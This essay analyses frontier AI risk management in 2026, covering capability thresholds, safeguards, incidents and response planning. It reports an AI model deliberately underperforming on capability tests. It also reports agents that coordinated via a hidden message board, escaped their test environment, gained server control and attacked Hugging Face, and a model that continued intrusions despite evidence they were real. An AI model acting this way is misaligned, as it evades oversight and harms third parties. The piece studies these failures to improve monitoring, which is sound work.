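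The safeguards also affected legitimate users. A first monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second classified them as dangerous or harmless. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor flagged 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. In ordinary use, where dangerous requests are much rarer, the harmless share of flagged content would probably be higher.

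OpenAI kept the precaution after the product's launch. It used almost the same wording for GPT-5 and was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had done everything its framework required. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online commentary, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls for a High model, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to test such a claim anyway.

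### GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software. OpenAI defines "High" capability in cybersecurity as removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. From past incidents, it concluded that a severe attack takes three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill, and these tests can rule out High capability but not confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that passing all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

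GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. An attack counted as completed if any of 16 attempts worked, so a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would complete an attack 56% of the time. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. But OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.2-Codex High, because it fell short on consistency. A rule that clears a model for failing one test needs a margin for error, because otherwise a few unlucky attempts could exempt a dangerous model from the safeguards.

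A model might also fail a test on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. Refusing to answer can also make a model look less capable, and OpenAI partly corrects for this in biology by counting refusals as successes.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the longer scenarios, which required planning over many stages. These mixed results made "cannot rule out" a fair description.

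Much of the precaution's burden fell on security researchers, whose work can look like an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, automated monitors send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect only "a very small portion" of traffic. People who often used the riskier functions also had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI later extended its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

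In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had a few days of test results and the opinions of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

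Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

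The doubt about Astra took less than a month to settle, while the doubt about biology has lasted more than a year. This is because a tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can responsibly ask a novice to make a real biological weapon.

OpenAI planned to release Astra but at first limit its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Further filters were meant to catch the rest. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

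OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how much time and computing power precautions can take. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The delays and extra computing can't all be put down to the doubt about Astra, because the pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

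At the 20% figure, monitoring work that costs $1 billion a year would cost $200 million. If monitoring would halve the loss from a $100 billion disaster, it is worth paying for under the cost-loss rule when the yearly chance of that disaster is above 0.4%. A company with a serious doubt about a Critical model could easily put the chance that high.

### What the laboratory trial can and cannot show

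In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial check on the two decisions about biology by reporting the trial that forecasters had tried to predict. The trial resembles Karnofsky's limit eval, because beginners had to do the laboratory work themselves. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no protocols and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Besides the internet, one group had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

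Four of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the trial is compatible with anything from 1.6% to 17% succeeding with it.

Nine successes in total are weak evidence. The results are only about two and a half times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, using the best-fitting underlying rate in each case. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance of doubling at more than one in four. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

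Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all the tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and people, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site, which organised the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

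It is hard to say whether the models were below the companies' thresholds, because "significantly assist" and "meaningfully help" are not defined numerically. The trial is good evidence that the models fell short if the words mean a tenfold increase in success on these tasks, but it does not settle the question if they mean a 1.5-fold increase. The trial also left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining restricted materials and releasing the agent, and did not study how much AI might help an expert.

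Newer models and more practised users could do better than those in the trial. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. These tasks don't require steady hands or sterile technique, so the results don't contradict the laboratory trial. But DNA design, one of the steps where the trial's participants got stuck, is mostly computer work.

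The trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong to act. Its results came out almost nine months after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4, and by then newer models were on the market. A company that had waited for them would have released several models without the extra protection. Even if those early models turn out to have been harmless, filters at a moderate cost were a reasonable precaution for that period.

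### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The hardest part of an if-then commitment to keep has been the last one, the promise to delay a model if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's policy had implied such a promise since 2023, but version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed it. Karnofsky had included the delay in his 2024 definition of an if-then commitment, and according to GovAI, he led the work on the new version.

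Anthropic gave two main reasons. One was that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, which is the collective action problem described earlier. The other was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. The public could then get a false picture of the risk.

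The second reason applies especially to rules triggered by doubt. Suppose a company's staff see a 30% chance that a model is over a threshold. If the response is a filter that costs $50 million, they lose little by saying so. If it is an open-ended pause that costs $10 billion, anyone who wants to continue has a strong motive to look for a more reassuring test. In the four cases above, the companies acted on incomplete evidence by using filters, identity checks, restricted access and delays of weeks. None of these responses required a company to stop for as long as the doubt lasted.

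The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for government action. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and that some people trust its commitments less as a result.

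Version 3.0 keeps some commitments that don't depend on competitors, including the protections introduced with Opus 4. It turns others into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but calls them non-binding.

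Williams and Freund think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Keeping it would have sent a more credible warning than reporting that the risk is too high and carrying on anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one company's pause would directly lower it to 4.9%. If the pause also had a 10% chance of leading to laws that cut the risk to 2%, the warning would lower the expected risk by about another 0.3 percentage points, three times as much as the pause's direct effect. Anthropic's argument about competitors leaves out the warning's effect.

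They also argue that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could have made less demanding promises too, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability. Other companies copied Anthropic's original policy and may now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

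Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little to the risk, even when that was false. They prefer that Anthropic openly admit it may proceed and report regularly on the danger.

That is a fair defence of dropping an unlimited promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but a less convincing reason to promise no delay at all. The argument about competitors applies mainly to long pauses, because a leading company is unlikely to lose its position over a few weeks' delay. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A company could promise a delay of that length whenever it cannot rule out a new level of danger, and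 use the time for the tests most likely to settle the question.

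## What protects people when the hazard cannot be monitored?

A developer that responds to a possible danger with filters or restricted access relies on those safeguards working, and on somebody noticing if they don't. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed serious failures in their own operations that had gone unnoticed or misunderstood, in some cases for months.

### What went unseen in 2026

Anthropic introduced its filters for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the conversations contractors had with its models to provide training feedback. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no checks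 that could stop even an attacker with few resources.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately ask for harmful things to test a model. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, but by the rule of three, finding none in 30 transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about 10% of the 378 red-teaming ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. The attacker's requests would have looked much like those of the other red-teamers.

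Anthropic was also late to discover the break-ins that happened during its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

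In August, transcripts that the first search had missed revealed a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that it then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had at the time.

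OpenAI's staff saw more of the warning signs. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August about the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
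| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
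| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links them to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Yet Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

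Better monitoring would have helped in all these cases, but each needed a different improvement. Anthropic had no log of what its filters would have caught, and nobody had searched its transcripts of the break-ins. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

### Counting near misses

Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program has assessed how serious warning signs at American reactors are. It examines events that plants must report, such as failed pumps and lost power. Analysts enter each event into a model of the plant, mark whatever failed as failed, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. They then calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. An event counts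 as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the crew then has a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Analysts can also add up the results for many events. If 1,000 reactor-years produced 20 precursors at 1 in 1,000 and two at 1 in 100, the total would be 0.04 expected accidents, or one in 25,000 reactor-years. A count of accidents alone, with none observed, would show only that the rate was probably below one in 330. The lower figure depends on the plant model, but it makes use of events that an accident count ignores.

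A near miss helps only if the lesson reaches other people. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators, who recovered in time. An engineer at the company that made the reactor urged the company to send new instructions to other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the core partly melted.

An AI programme could count events that leave fewer barriers between a model and severe harm. Examples are a safeguard that was switched off, a stolen login, a model that got out of its test environment, or a conversation that gave real help with a weapon. The conditional probabilities would be much harder to estimate than for a reactor. For the contractor lapse, suppose that 1 in a million people with such access would attempt a biological attack, and that the model's help would turn 1 in 1,000 such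 attempts from a failure into a success. With 50,000 people, the conditional probability of an attack would be

50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. Both inputs are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Comparisons between lapses are more reliable because the unknown later steps partly cancel out. In spring 2026, a few contractors used a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, they could use Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Far fewer people had access than in the longer lapse, but the model was stronger. Analysts could rank the two incidents by number of people, duration and model ability without knowing how many attackers exist.

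The method would have been more useful for the attack on Hugging Face, where engineers could examine the remaining barriers directly. On 27 June, staff could have asked which barriers still kept the agents from reaching an outside company. Agents had already used the same server to reach the internet in May, so the answer would not have been reassuring. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

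A precursor programme works only if someone notices the precursors. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But when Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on three of its own incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Both companies ran these checks after they knew what to look for, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar failure.

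### Safeguards that don't require anyone to spot the danger

Some safeguards protect people even if nobody knows that an AI model is dangerous or that somebody is misusing it. A company that sells synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. It can do this whether the customer learned what to order from a model, a textbook or a colleague. Williams and colleagues' experts expected a package of measures that included such screening to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

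Screening DNA orders works only if sellers do it well. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening also does not stop attacks that require no synthetic DNA, and it may miss orders for sequences that are not on any list.

Security for model weights also works without a forecast of what a thief would do with them. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Even so, thezvi points out that Anthropic's precautions in August did not aim to stop a national government. Weight security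 loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model.

Restricted access prevents harm only if the people with access are trustworthy and the restrictions hold. The contractors were a restricted group, but there were 50,000 of them and they were vetted unevenly. The stolen key also let some of them bypass the restrictions. Limiting access to a short list of customers the developer had vetted itself would have been safer, but it would have excluded many people with good reasons to use the model.

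Medical countermeasures are the last protection if all of this fails. The first COVID-19 vaccine reached the American public in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021, the G7 governments backed a goal of 100 days for future pandemics. If an epidemic killed 4,000 people a day until a vaccine stopped it, having the vaccine after 100 days instead of 330 would save

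230 × 4,000 = 920,000 lives

This assumes that factories and clinics could keep up, which would be difficult. Vaccine makers would also need to recognise the new disease quickly, and decades of research have failed to produce effective vaccines for some pathogens. But faster vaccine production would be valuable even if no AI-enabled attack ever happened, because natural epidemics will continue.

### Checking the argument and the equipment

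A regulator can require a developer to explain in writing why its product is safe enough. This document, called a safety case, divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can ask which claims the conclusion depends on and what would happen if one were false. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

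A safety case can also give false confidence. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the plane was safe, and had missed serious dangers. An independent adviser had supported the safety case.

Anthropic's February Risk Report had many features of a safety case, including numbered claims with supporting evidence. But the company published it while the filters were off for contractors, and later acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of what the risk was in February. A reviewer could have checked every step of the published argument without finding the problem. Government testers had also attacked Anthropic's safeguards,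 and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the testers with real improvements. But trying to get around working filters does not reveal a route where the filters are off.

Developers therefore need to test whether each safeguard is running, on every route by which people can reach a model. One way is to send a harmless message that the filter should always block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. Engineers have a simple formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails λ times a year on average, and staff test it every *T* years and repair it at once, it is out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. For a filter that fails once in ten years:

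| How often staff test it | Share of time it is out of action |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5% |
| Once a week | about 0.1% |
| Once a day | about 0.014% |

The contractors produced an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day. A daily test on their platform could have limited the unfiltered exchanges to roughly that number, instead of 133 million. Such a test takes little effort and requires no estimate of how many attackers there are, but it does require a complete list of routes and an alarm that does not depend on the setting that controls the filter. In Anthropic's case, a single setting disabled both the filters and the log, the kind of shared failure that aviation rules are meant to prevent. OpenAI is now adding automated checks of whether its controls work as intended.

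Developers should test the factual claims in their arguments too. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to a setup mistake, partly because its models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

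The outside reviews of the 2026 incidents differ in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That excluded the May messages, the June alert and the week in which OpenAI discovered its agents' role. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports but had not done so by August.

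Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the August report. The model had access to internal documents and took 24 minutes. It criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", which was useful, and Anthropic published the criticism. But a model from the same company is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, particularly when the question is whether that company's models can be trusted.

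### Preparing for failure

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Nuclear and public health authorities agree in advance on whom to notify and what their warnings mean, but the people responding to an AI emergency might have to discuss these things for the first time while it is happening.

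Such planning could include emergency access for verified security teams, which an AI developer would arrange before an attack so that its safeguards don't obstruct the victims. When Hugging Face was attacked, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked some of this work. According to Tom's Hardware, the company ended the attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model.

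OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, an agreed procedure for exchanging such details might have identified the source three days sooner.

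A response plan should also name the people who can stop a model and specify what happens if they are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff allowed a suspicious test to continue. Under its new rules, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the people called in for a severe alert can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds. These changes will interrupt more tests that are harmless, but delaying a test by an hour usually matters little.

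Developers also need rules for restarting tests after an incident. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken control of the server. It had rebuilt the server and blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, but agents got back online within a day or so. A better rule would have required a closely supervised escape attempt before the tests resumed. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do this before they test its models with reduced safeguards.

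Withdrawing a model can also take longer than expected. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but six days later the company found another version still in use. A developer can't withdraw a model quickly unless it knows where every copy is running.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An authority would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could then spot gaps in advance, for instance if two plans relied on the same team. Companies might have to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to follow their plans.

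Nobody has tried this registry for AI, and the plans could easily become documents that nobody uses. Companies also have reasons to resist it, since a public commitment limits what they can do in a crisis. Exercises would show whether people could carry out their plans, but they would help only if somebody fixed the faults they revealed. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic, and many of the weaknesses remained when COVID-19 arrived.

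### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100

The table compares the four approaches if the true risk is 100 times the estimate. An error of this size is realistic. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report treated a 1 in 50 chance per decade as a high estimate for a catastrophe from novel biological weapons, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

| Approach | Cost | What people must foresee | If the risk is 100 times higher |
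|---|---|---|---|
| Count precursors | Low: analysts and compulsory reports | Which events lead towards harm | The count may reveal the error |
| Use safeguards that need no detection | From low for DNA screening to billions of dollars for vaccines | The general route to harm, such as a pathogen | They prevent the same share of a larger harm |
| Review a safety case and test safeguards | Moderate for the review, low for the tests | Every important claim and route of access | The conclusion may be wrong, but the tests still work |
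| Prepare to respond | Moderate: staff time, exercises, spare capacity | Who must act, more than how the event starts | The plan is more likely to be needed |

Of these measures, only precursor counts could correct the estimate before a disaster. If a company expects one serious lapse every ten years and has three in four months, its estimate is almost certainly too low. But the count would look normal if the company was right about the rate of lapses and wrong about how many attackers could exploit them, which may well be the larger uncertainty for AI-enabled weapons.

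When a safeguard is cheap, underestimating the risk can cost far more than overestimating it. Suppose a government estimates that an AI-enabled epidemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would cause a $1 trillion loss, and it can halve the expected loss by spending $20 million a year.

| True yearly chance | Expected loss prevented per year | Gain after the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
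| 1 in a million | $0.5 million | −$19.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $4.98 billion |

An estimate that is 100 times too high wastes less than $20 million a year of government money, while one that is 100 times too low costs about 250 times as much if the government has no safeguard. At the original estimate, a safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would be worth buying only if it had other benefits, such as the protection vaccine capacity gives against natural epidemics.

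The four approaches also differ in how soon they can start. A developer could begin daily tests of its filters within weeks and name the people who can stop a model even sooner. New vaccine capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits until precursors show its estimate was too low may not have enough time.
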